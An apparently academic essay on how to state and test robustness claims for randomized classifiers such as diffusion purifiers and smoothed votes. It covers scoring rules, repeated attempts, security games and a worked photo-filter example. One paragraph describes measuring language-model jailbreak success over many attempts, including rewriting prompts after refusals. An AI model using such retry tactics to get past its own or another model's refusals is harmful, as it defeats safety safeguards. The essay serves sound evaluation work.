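| 0.6 | 60% | over 99.9% | 75% |

Another option is to record the mean error over many draws, which gives e itself without the luck of a single draw.

Most evaluations of diffusion purifiers run the finished adversarial image through the system once. Kassis and colleagues call this statistically invalid, since one run cannot reveal an image's error probability. The objection is correct for a single image but too strong for a test set. If each run uses fresh randomness, the share of wrong labels is an unbiased estimate of the average error on those inputs. That estimate is noisy, though, because these attacks take a lot of compute and so test sets are small. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports three trials on the same 60 images. With one draw per image, DiffPure's accuracy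 was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 draws, it ranged only from 55.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two images.

Papers use "mean" for different calculations. Wang and colleagues include the average error over all runs and images, which estimates the expected error that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues defend. Kassis and colleagues object that a few fragile images can dominate this average. That seems wrong, because each image can contribute at most its own share of the test set. Their other objection is better founded. The average mixes failures of individual runs with failures of images, so readers can't tell from it how many images would withstand repeated attempts.

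*MEFA* averages the classifier's scores over 50 purifications and then takes the label with the highest average. This approximates the deterministic classifier that infinitely many purifications would define. It is a different system from one that purifies once, and its accuracy can be higher or lower. Under a full-gradient attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 43.5% with one draw to 41.8% with 50. Under the much weaker BPDA attack, it rose from 80.4% to 86.1%. Judging by the table above, this is because combining many draws makes images with e below one half safer and those with e above one half more vulnerable. Most images stay below one half under a weak attack, but a strong attack pushes many past it.

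The any-failure rule fits an attacker who needs only one success, and it produces the lowest accuracies. Kassis and colleagues compared it with a majority vote, using full gradients. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255 and ran the purifier ten times per image. On ImageNet they used a budget of 4/255 and ran it eight times.

| Purifier and data | Accuracy if any failure counts | Accuracy under majority vote |
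|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, convolutional classifier | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, transformer classifier | 21.09% | 32.81% |

For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, the choice of scoring rule changes robust accuracy by 22 points. Correcting the gradients lowered it by about 20 points, from the 36.91% that the full-gradient attack of Wang and colleagues had left under the any-failure rule. A reader who compares two papers without checking their scoring rules could easily mistake a change of rule for a better attack.

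The 17.19% is also probably not a ten-attempt accuracy. As Kassis and colleagues describe the protocol, the attack makes ten runs at every step and stops at the first success, so over 100 steps an image may face up to 1,000 draws. If the attack has no effect on an image and e stays at 0.001 throughout, ten draws would break it 1% of the time, and 1,000 draws 63% of the time. Counting all the draws is right for an attacker who sends every intermediate image to the live service. If the attacker runs the steps offline, a lucky draw does not carry over to the live system.

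*MEFA* criticizes attacks that report success at the first misclassification. It rescored DiffAttack's images and found 55.5% accuracy with one new draw and 61.6% with 50, compared with the 46.88% originally reported. The two evaluations may have used different test images, so some of the gap may come from sampling. Still, most of the misclassifications that a new draw does not reproduce were probably luck.

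The BPDA results in *DiffBreak* also suggest that a weak attack can look strong if it gets enough draws. BPDA left DiffPure with 72.27% accuracy under majority vote but 32.81% under the any-failure rule, which is lower than the accuracy Wang and colleagues reached with full gradients. Evaluators could measure this effect by running the same procedure with the perturbation size set to zero. Any accuracy lost on the unmodified images would come from repetition alone.

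Some figures that look like single-draw results may also come from several attempts. According to Kassis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues run the finished image 20 times and count the attack as successful if the classifier is wrong in any run. If they also used this rule to get their 41.02% accuracy for a purifier with a secret draw, accuracy on the same inputs would be higher with only one submission, and the difference from the known-draw accuracy would be larger than it appeared.

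**Majority vote.** Kassis and colleagues recommend majority voting both as a deployed defense and as a scoring rule. They consider a single purification reliable only if almost no draw leads to an error. But a score computed by majority vote does not apply to a system that purifies only once. The vote is also still random, so at e = 0.2 an attacker with a hundred attempts has about a 69% chance of beating a vote over eleven draws.

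The low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, which is outside the usual budget, reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3% even with 128 copies in the vote.

Recent papers differ in how many random samples they give the defense. *TARO* gives it 20, the same number as the attack, whereas the earlier evaluation whose setup it follows gave the defense more. The number of samples is part of the classifier, so papers that use different numbers are testing different systems, even if the purifier is identical.

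### Reporting a curve

An evaluator can report accuracy for every k up to M instead of choosing one value, by saving the finished adversarial images and classifying each one M times with new random draws. Rescoring the images takes much less time than building them. *MEFA* reports 27 seconds per image for rescoring an energy-based purifier, compared with 13 minutes for the full evaluation.

If an image failed in m of its M runs, the natural estimate of its chance of withstanding k attempts is (1 − m/M)^k. This is slightly too high on average, again because the power function curves upward. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain no failure:

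C(M − m, k) / C(M, k),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of M. For one failure in 50 runs and k = 10, it gives 0.80, and the natural estimate gives 0.82. Averaging the unbiased estimate over the test images gives the accuracy after k attempts. The formula needs at least k runs per image, so a claim about a hundred attempts cannot rest on ten runs.

A claim about a single image requires many runs of the classifier on that image. If an image passes 1,000 runs without a failure, its error probability could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at most 5% of the time, an evaluator needs about 585 runs without a failure.

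Large language models raise the same problem, because they usually sample their answers and may refuse a harmful request on one run and comply on the next. Some system cards from 2025 and 2026, which report a new model's capabilities and safety tests, give attack success rates within one, ten and a hundred attempts. This is more informative than a single rate, provided the card explains what counts as an attempt. Resending the same prompt tests only the model's randomness, as in the Nag Factor. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal is also searching for a better input, so p^N no longer applies.

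The shape of the curve helps tell these cases apart. If 5% of single attempts succeeded, every scenario were equally hard, and attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed in about 40% of scenarios within ten attempts and in more than 99% within a hundred. A flatter curve means some scenarios are much harder than others, or the attacker's attempts are too similar. A steeper curve means the attacker is learning from refusals.

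## How to write a claim that covers inputs and randomness

An accuracy figure means little unless readers know what the attacker saw, how many attempts it had and how the evaluator scored them. Cryptographers address the same problem by stating a security claim as a game, with rules for what the attacker receives, what it may do and what counts as winning. Sharad and colleagues defined such a game for classifiers, including randomized ones.

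### The security game

The attacker receives a budget ε, a number of submissions N, a set of ordinary test images and some of the classifier's code. The amount of code sets the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker gets all of it, a gray-box attacker might get the network but not the defense, and a black-box attacker gets only public information. The attacker then works with two oracles, programs that answer requests without showing how they reach the answer:

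- **Classify** takes any input and returns the classifier's label for it.
- **Attack** takes a test image x and a modified version x'. It runs the classifier on x', adds one to a counter n if x' is within the budget and gets a wrong label, and returns nothing.

After N submissions to Attack, the game ends with the success rate n/N. Against a deterministic classifier, the attacker could hand over a list of N images. Sharad and colleagues introduced the Attack oracle because a randomized classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples, which also makes the success rate a random variable. If each of 100 submissions succeeds with probability 0.3, n/N typically lands within about five points of 30%. A claim therefore has to state whether its limit applies to the average of n/N or is a value that n/N seldom exceeds. Sharad and colleagues repeated each measurement in their experiments 200 times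 and reported the average.

The Attack oracle accepts only one x' for each starting image. Sharad and colleagues want to stop an attacker from changing a few pixels of a successful image and getting credit for it repeatedly, which is sensible when the score is a count of successes. But the rule also excludes the attacker Lucas and colleagues worry about, who fails on the first attempt and tries again. A defense could do very well in this game and still fail within a day on a service that allows retries. Allowing k submissions per starting image, and counting the image as lost once if any of them succeeds, includes this attacker without rewarding near-copies.

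In the game, an attack that aims at any wrong label succeeds when the label of x' differs from the classifier's label for x. When the classifier is randomized, both labels are random. With two labels and a classifier that is right on 90% of runs, two runs on the same unmodified photograph disagree 18% of the time, so an attacker who changes nothing succeeds almost twice as often as the classifier errs. Comparing the label of x' with the true label y removes the problem.

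The attacker also chooses which images to submit. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 10 of 100 test images and never on the rest. If the attacker submits all N = 100 images, the success rate is 10%. If the attacker submits only N = 10, the success rate is 100%, because the attacker chooses the ten vulnerable images.

Finally, an attacker can use queries to Classify as practice that doesn't count as an attack attempt. Sharad and colleagues note that these queries give a white-box attacker nothing extra, since someone with the full code can run the classifier themselves. This holds only if no secret persists between calls. If a live service reuses a secret seed, its answers carry information about the seed that attackers can't get from their own copy. On a live service, every query may also be a real attempt, because a spam filter, for example, delivers or blocks every email it labels.

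### The general claim

With those changes, the game turns into a claim that can hold both a worst case and a probability:

for every attacker in the stated class, Pr( f(x'_i; r_i) ≠ y for at least one i ≤ k ) ≤ p.

Here x'_1 to x'_k are the attacker's submissions, all from B(x), and r_i is the random draw the classifier uses for submission i. "For every attacker" covers the choice of inputs, and the probability is over the randomness, which can come from up to three sources.

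The randomness in a robustness claim can come from the classifier's draws or from the attacker's, such as the random starting point of PGD. A claim about every attacker doesn't need to account for the attacker's randomness, because a randomized attacker does no better than one who always uses the most successful random choice, and the class of attackers normally includes both. The attacker's randomness matters when an evaluator reports a single attack, since another run from different starting points may do better.

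The test inputs are the third, and including them is optional. Averaging over them hides how the risk is spread across inputs, as with systems A and B in the first section, but the average still gives a weak limit on how many inputs can have a high risk. If the average risk is 2%, at most 20% of inputs can have a risk above 10%, because a larger group would push the average past 2%. A defender who wants to make a stronger claim can state two numbers, as in "for at least 95% of inputs, the risk over the draws is at most 1%".

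### Nine things to fill in

**Test population.** The average over test inputs describes an attacker who must use a typical input, but many attackers can choose from several. If 2% of photographs are vulnerable, an attacker with 100 suitable photographs will have at least one vulnerable photograph with 87% probability. The claim should name the population and state whether the attacker is given the starting input or chooses it.

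For images, a claim can define the perturbation set by a distance and a budget, as long as it also states whether x' must be a valid image file with whole-number grey levels. For other data, a distance may be unsuitable. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where the modified program only has to keep its malicious behavior.

"White-box" does not specify what the attacker knows about the random draw r. Lucas and colleagues quote a defense paper that recommends randomness as protection against an omnipotent adversary, but such an adversary would know the draw, and randomness protects only against attackers who don't. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret that is easy to replace after a leak and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Fresh noise is acceptable under this rule if its distribution is public. A fixed random vector added to the network's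 output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A claim may also limit the attacker's time. Sharad and colleagues think randomized classifiers may be safe where the attacker must produce the input in real time. Such a claim needs a time limit in seconds and a description of the hardware, and it gets weaker as hardware improves.

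A complete claim specifies what feedback the attacker sees (labels, scores or nothing) and whether it arrives before the next submission. Guarantees for randomized algorithms often assume that the inputs are independent of the algorithm's random choices. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026), a paper on small random summaries of large datasets, describes how this assumption can fail once earlier outputs influence later inputs, in ordinary use as well as under attack. The simple remedy is to answer each query with a fresh copy of the random structure. If copies are reused, the number of queries the structure can withstand grows roughly with the square of the number of copies, provided the answers reveal little enough. A classifier that rotates through a stock of stored noise patterns is in a similar position, but the same rates may not carry over.

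An attacker can learn from the fact that two answers differ. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defense against attackers who query for scores, and considers a version that randomly returns one of two values. An attacker who knows the design can repeat a query until both values have appeared, using about five times as many queries. The proposed defense is therefore deterministic.

A claim that allows an attacker k attempts must specify whether k is counted per photograph, per account or per day, and what uses up an attempt. If the attacker can query a copy of the system offline, only submissions to the live system count. If a rejected upload carries no penalty and leaves no record, the number of attempts has no limit, and the claim has to hold for any number of them.

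**When the draws are renewed.** A system can draw new random values for every call, every session, or every distinct input, or only once. Drawing per distinct input seems to remove the benefit of resubmitting the same input. *ADS-C* (2026) does something similar to stop rivals from training a copy of a classifier on its answers. Part of its mechanism is a random mask that depends on the input and a fixed seed, so repeating a query returns the same answer and averaging doesn't help. The drawback is that some inputs always get the wrong answer.

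Using one fixed draw per input works less well against an attacker who wants a single wrong label. Changing one pixel value of x' by 1/255 makes a distinct input, with a new draw and nearly the same error probability. An attacker who submits a hundred such variants is about as likely to succeed as one who submits x' a hundred times to a system with fresh draws. A claim that relies on per-input draws should therefore count each variant as an attempt.

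**Aggregation and abstention.** A vote over ten draws is a different classifier from a single draw, so the claim has to specify the number of draws per prediction and whether labels or scores are combined. If the system can abstain, the claim should also specify whether an abstention counts as a failure. An abstention need not count as a failure for a malware scanner that quarantines what it cannot classify, but it probably should for a braking system.

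A robustness claim should report p alongside the error rate without any attack, because a classifier that blocks every email has an excellent p for spam.

Attack results give only a lower bound on the risk. Only a proof or a complete enumeration directly shows that the risk is at most p. A defender who has only attack results can either report the attack and its result or claim an upper bound and argue for it separately.

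The familiar kinds of claim are particular ways of filling in these items.

| Claim | When the draw happens | What the attacker knows of it | Useful attempts | What chance remains in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-draw | after each submission | its distribution | one, or a stated k | test inputs and draws |
| Known-draw | before each submission | everything | one, or a stated k | test inputs and draws |
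| Published fixed seed | once, before release | everything | any number | test inputs |
| Secret fixed seed | once, before release | its distribution and whatever the answers reveal | k different inputs | test inputs and the choice of seed |
| Certified, exact vote | never | nothing to know | any number | test inputs |
| Certified, sampled vote | after each submission | its distribution | a stated k | test inputs and draws |

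### Four claims rewritten

**"70.64% robust accuracy under white-box attack"** gives the published figure for DiffPure's smaller classifier but omits the budget, the attack, the number of submissions and the fact that the attacker did not know the draws. With those details, the claim would have accurately reported one experiment: "AutoAttack, with gradients from the adjoint method, left 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it could change each pixel value by 8/255 and did not see the draws." It still would not have covered every attacker. After Lee and Kim's attack, the evidence supports only an upper limit: "Against one submission at 8/255 with secret draws, this system labels at most about 47% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. No lower limit is known."

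**"Certified with 99.9% confidence."** *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* uses this wording for the number of samples needed to certify a radius, and elsewhere describes smoothing as a way to provide confidence in predictions. A reader could easily combine the two and take the 99.9%, which covers only the sampling during certification, as confidence in the label. For the image with a radius of 0.64 from the earlier example, the evidence licenses this:

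"The smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of 0.64 of this image. We estimated the radius from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, with a procedure that overstates it for at most one image in a thousand. Each call to the live system returns a label that differs from the smoothed classifier's with probability at most 0.001, and the system may decline to answer."

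Xie and colleagues wrote that "randomization makes the network much more robust to adversarial images," referring to random resizing and padding. Lucas and colleagues quote this sentence as an example of the view they dispute. Sharad and colleagues define a defended classifier as more robust against a given attack if that attack succeeds much less often or needs a much larger budget. By this definition, the sentence was true of the attacks that Xie and colleagues ran, but it would also be true of almost any defense that disrupts one attack. The sentence doesn't say whether it holds for every attacker. The experiments by Xie and colleagues and the later ones support a more specific claim: "At a budget of 0.031 on ImageNet, the defense kept 32.8% accuracy against an attack that averaged over a small fixed set of patterns, and 0% against one that kept sampling new patterns."

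*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) presents a defense that randomly rescales the scores a classifier returns, and reports that it cuts the attacker's success rate "by at least around 45%". Its adaptive test combined EOT with the Square attack, which needs scores but no gradients, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations and averaged up to ten queries in each, for a maximum of 10,000 queries per image. Further tests averaged up to 100 queries per iteration. The test is more specific than many, but the headline figure omits these details. It is also unclear whether 45% is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If the success rate started at 80%, it would fall to 44% in the first case and 35% in the second.

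A fair version would read, "An attacker who sees only the returned scores and uses the Square attack with up to 10,000 queries per image succeeds less often by at least this many points." The claim should go no further, because multiplying all the scores by one positive number never changes the top label, so an adversarial example built on a stolen copy of the network would work as well as before.

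### A worked claim for a photo filter

For example, a marketplace might ban the sale of certain knives and use a classifier to label each listing photo "allow" or "block". The classifier uses an adversarially trained network. It adds Gaussian noise to nine copies of the photo and takes a majority vote over the network's labels for them. A seller wants a photo of a banned knife to be labeled "allow".

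| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test population | photos of banned knives uploaded last year; the seller has one photo, not a choice of many |
| Perturbation set | each pixel value may change by up to 4/255 |
| Knowledge | code, weights and noise distribution, but no draws |
| Feedback | "allow" or "block" after each upload |
| Attempts | five uploads of versions of the same photo, identical or not |
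| Renewal | new noise for every upload, drawn after the upload arrives |
| Aggregation | majority of nine copies, no abstention |
| Bound | at least one of the five gets through with probability at most 10%, on average over photos |
| Evidence | attacks on 2,000 photos and a written argument |

The evaluators attack each of the 2,000 photos with PGD and EOT, then run the filter 200 times on each finished image, with new noise. Suppose that 1,760 photos are blocked every time, 160 get through in exactly 10 of their 200 runs, and 80 get through every time. On a single upload the average risk is

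0.04 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 4.4%.

For five uploads, the unbiased estimate from the previous section gives each of the 160 photos a 22.8% chance of getting through at least once, so

0.04 + 0.08 × 0.228 = 5.8%.

Because the draws are independent, sending the same x' five times is the right test here. Allowing for sampling error in the 2,000 photos, this attack's five-upload risk is below about 6.7% with 95% confidence.

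The 10% in the claim leaves a 3.3-point margin for what a better attack might achieve. This margin is a judgment and wasn't derived. Better attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy by far more than that, so the margin is reasonable only if the evaluators have good reasons to think their attack is close to the best one.

### Breaking the claim into parts

An assurance case is a structured argument that sets out such reasons. It divides a claim into supporting claims, attaches evidence to each, and records what would refute them. Engineers use assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants, where nobody can test every possible failure. For the photo filter, the top claim follows from the test results if three other statements are true.

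| Supporting claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The draws are fresh and secret. | Reviewers confirm that a cryptographic generator makes the noise after the upload arrives, and that no log stores its state. | Two servers add identical noise to the same test photo, or an engineer reconstructs a past draw from the logs. |
| A seller gets at most five attempts per photo. | In trials, a duplicate detector recognizes altered copies across accounts, and a person reviews the sixth. | A tester uploads a sixth version from a new account and the filter treats it as a new photo. |
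| The attack was strong enough. | Doubling the steps and the draws per step changes the result by less than half a point, and a much larger budget gets every photo through. | Any method within 4/255 gets more than 10% of photos through in five uploads with new noise. |

The first observation could arise when an operator clones a running server to handle more traffic. The clone may include the generator's state, in which case both servers produce the same sequence. Each server's noise would look random on its own, so the reviewers have to compare servers.

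It helps to calculate how much the risk would rise if each supporting claim were false. Suppose the evaluators also ran an attack with access to the noise, and it got 41% of photos through. If the draws leak, the risk is then at least about 41%, four times the bound. Removing the attempt limit raises the risk less at first. At 50 uploads per photo, the same results give a risk of 11.6%, just over the bound, because nearly all of the 160 photos with an occasional failure get through and the other 1,760 have shown no failures. But any of those 1,760 could still fail once in a hundred runs, even after passing 200, which adds little risk over five uploads and a lot over 500.

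Numbers like these also show whether the margin is large enough. If the engineers think there is a probability c that the draws leak, the overall risk from this attack is about

(1 − c) × 6.7% + c × 41%,

which stays below 10% only while c is less than roughly 0.096. A team that gives a leak a one-in-ten chance has already spent the whole margin, with nothing left for a better attack. The probability c is a degree of belief and nobody can measure it by repeated trials, so it should stay visible as a separate line instead of disappearing into p.

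The third supporting claim is the hardest to defend because the evidence for it is always a failure to find something. New evidence can weaken the claim without refuting it. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on photos where the gradient attack failed, researchers should re-examine the argument as well as add those photos to the count, even if the total stays under 10%.

The table also relies on two assumptions. The first is that the 2,000 photos resemble what sellers upload. Auditors could refute this by finding a type of listing photo, perhaps knives in their packaging, that the sample lacks and the filter often allows. The second is that the live filter is the one the evaluators tested. Moving it to cheaper hardware with coarser arithmetic, or cutting the nine copies to three, creates a new classifier. Running the old and new versions many times on a reference set would reveal a difference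 larger than the random draws explain.

The claim leaves out some attackers even if its argument is sound. A seller with 20 different knife photos, each with a 5.8% chance of being listed, has about a 70% chance of getting at least one listed if the outcomes are independent. If the marketplace cares more about this seller than the one in the claim, it should limit attempts per seller and write the claim about sellers.

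### What current standards ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as three mitigations that have proved resilient, and says that smoothing usually certifies only a subset of the test samples. Its description of smoothing fits the ideal vote but leaves out the sampled vote that users query. It does not offer a template for a claim that covers inputs and randomness.

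The taxonomy's definition of a white-box attacker covers knowledge of the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters and any mitigations in place, but doesn't mention the random draw. Two evaluators could both follow this definition and publish very different numbers for the same purifier if one gave the attacker the draw and the other gave only its distribution. The glossary describes EOT as a way to make adversarial examples survive real-world changes such as viewing angle, and doesn't mention its use against a defender's own randomness. The taxonomy mentions the random number generator as something an attacker might modify after gaining control of the source code, which is the threat behind the tampered noise in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*.

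NIST insists on strong adaptive attacks and complains that results in this field routinely can't be compared because papers use different assumptions and methods. Stating the draw, the attempts and the scoring rule would solve much of this problem for randomized classifiers.

The international standards on neural network robustness are hard to apply to classifiers with random outputs. ISO/IEC (2023), the standard on formal methods, models a classifier as a function that returns the label with the highest probability. The claim that changing a pixel leaves the label unchanged is then either true or false, and a formal method can prove it, find a counterexample or give no result. Deterministic classifiers and the exact smoothed vote fit this model. A classifier that draws noise on each call does not, because one wrong label cannot disprove a claim that allows a 5% error rate. An evaluator could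 still apply a formal method to the error probability function e(x') to check that e(x') is at most p throughout B(x).

ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of 24029-3, a companion standard on statistical methods, and lists the standard as a final draft registered for formal approval. The draft requires developers to specify and document their robustness objectives and metrics at the outset, start from the perturbations the system should withstand, and justify their thresholds. These requirements correspond closely to the test population, the perturbation set and the bound. The draft also recommends new statistical tests when deployment changes a network's arithmetic or software, which would cover the cheaper hardware in the photo filter example.

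The draft defines stability as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations of the input. A randomized classifier can give different outputs for the same input, so on a strict reading many are unstable even without an attack. The draft's example of robustness to random noise adds Gaussian or uniform noise to the test data, so the randomness is in the inputs, not the classifier. A developer applying the draft to a randomized system has to decide what "invariant" means. Two workable readings are that the most likely label stays the same and that all k runs agree with probability at least 1 − p. For the photo filter, the 160 photos that occasionally get through would count only under the second reading, so the developer should write down which reading the threshold uses.
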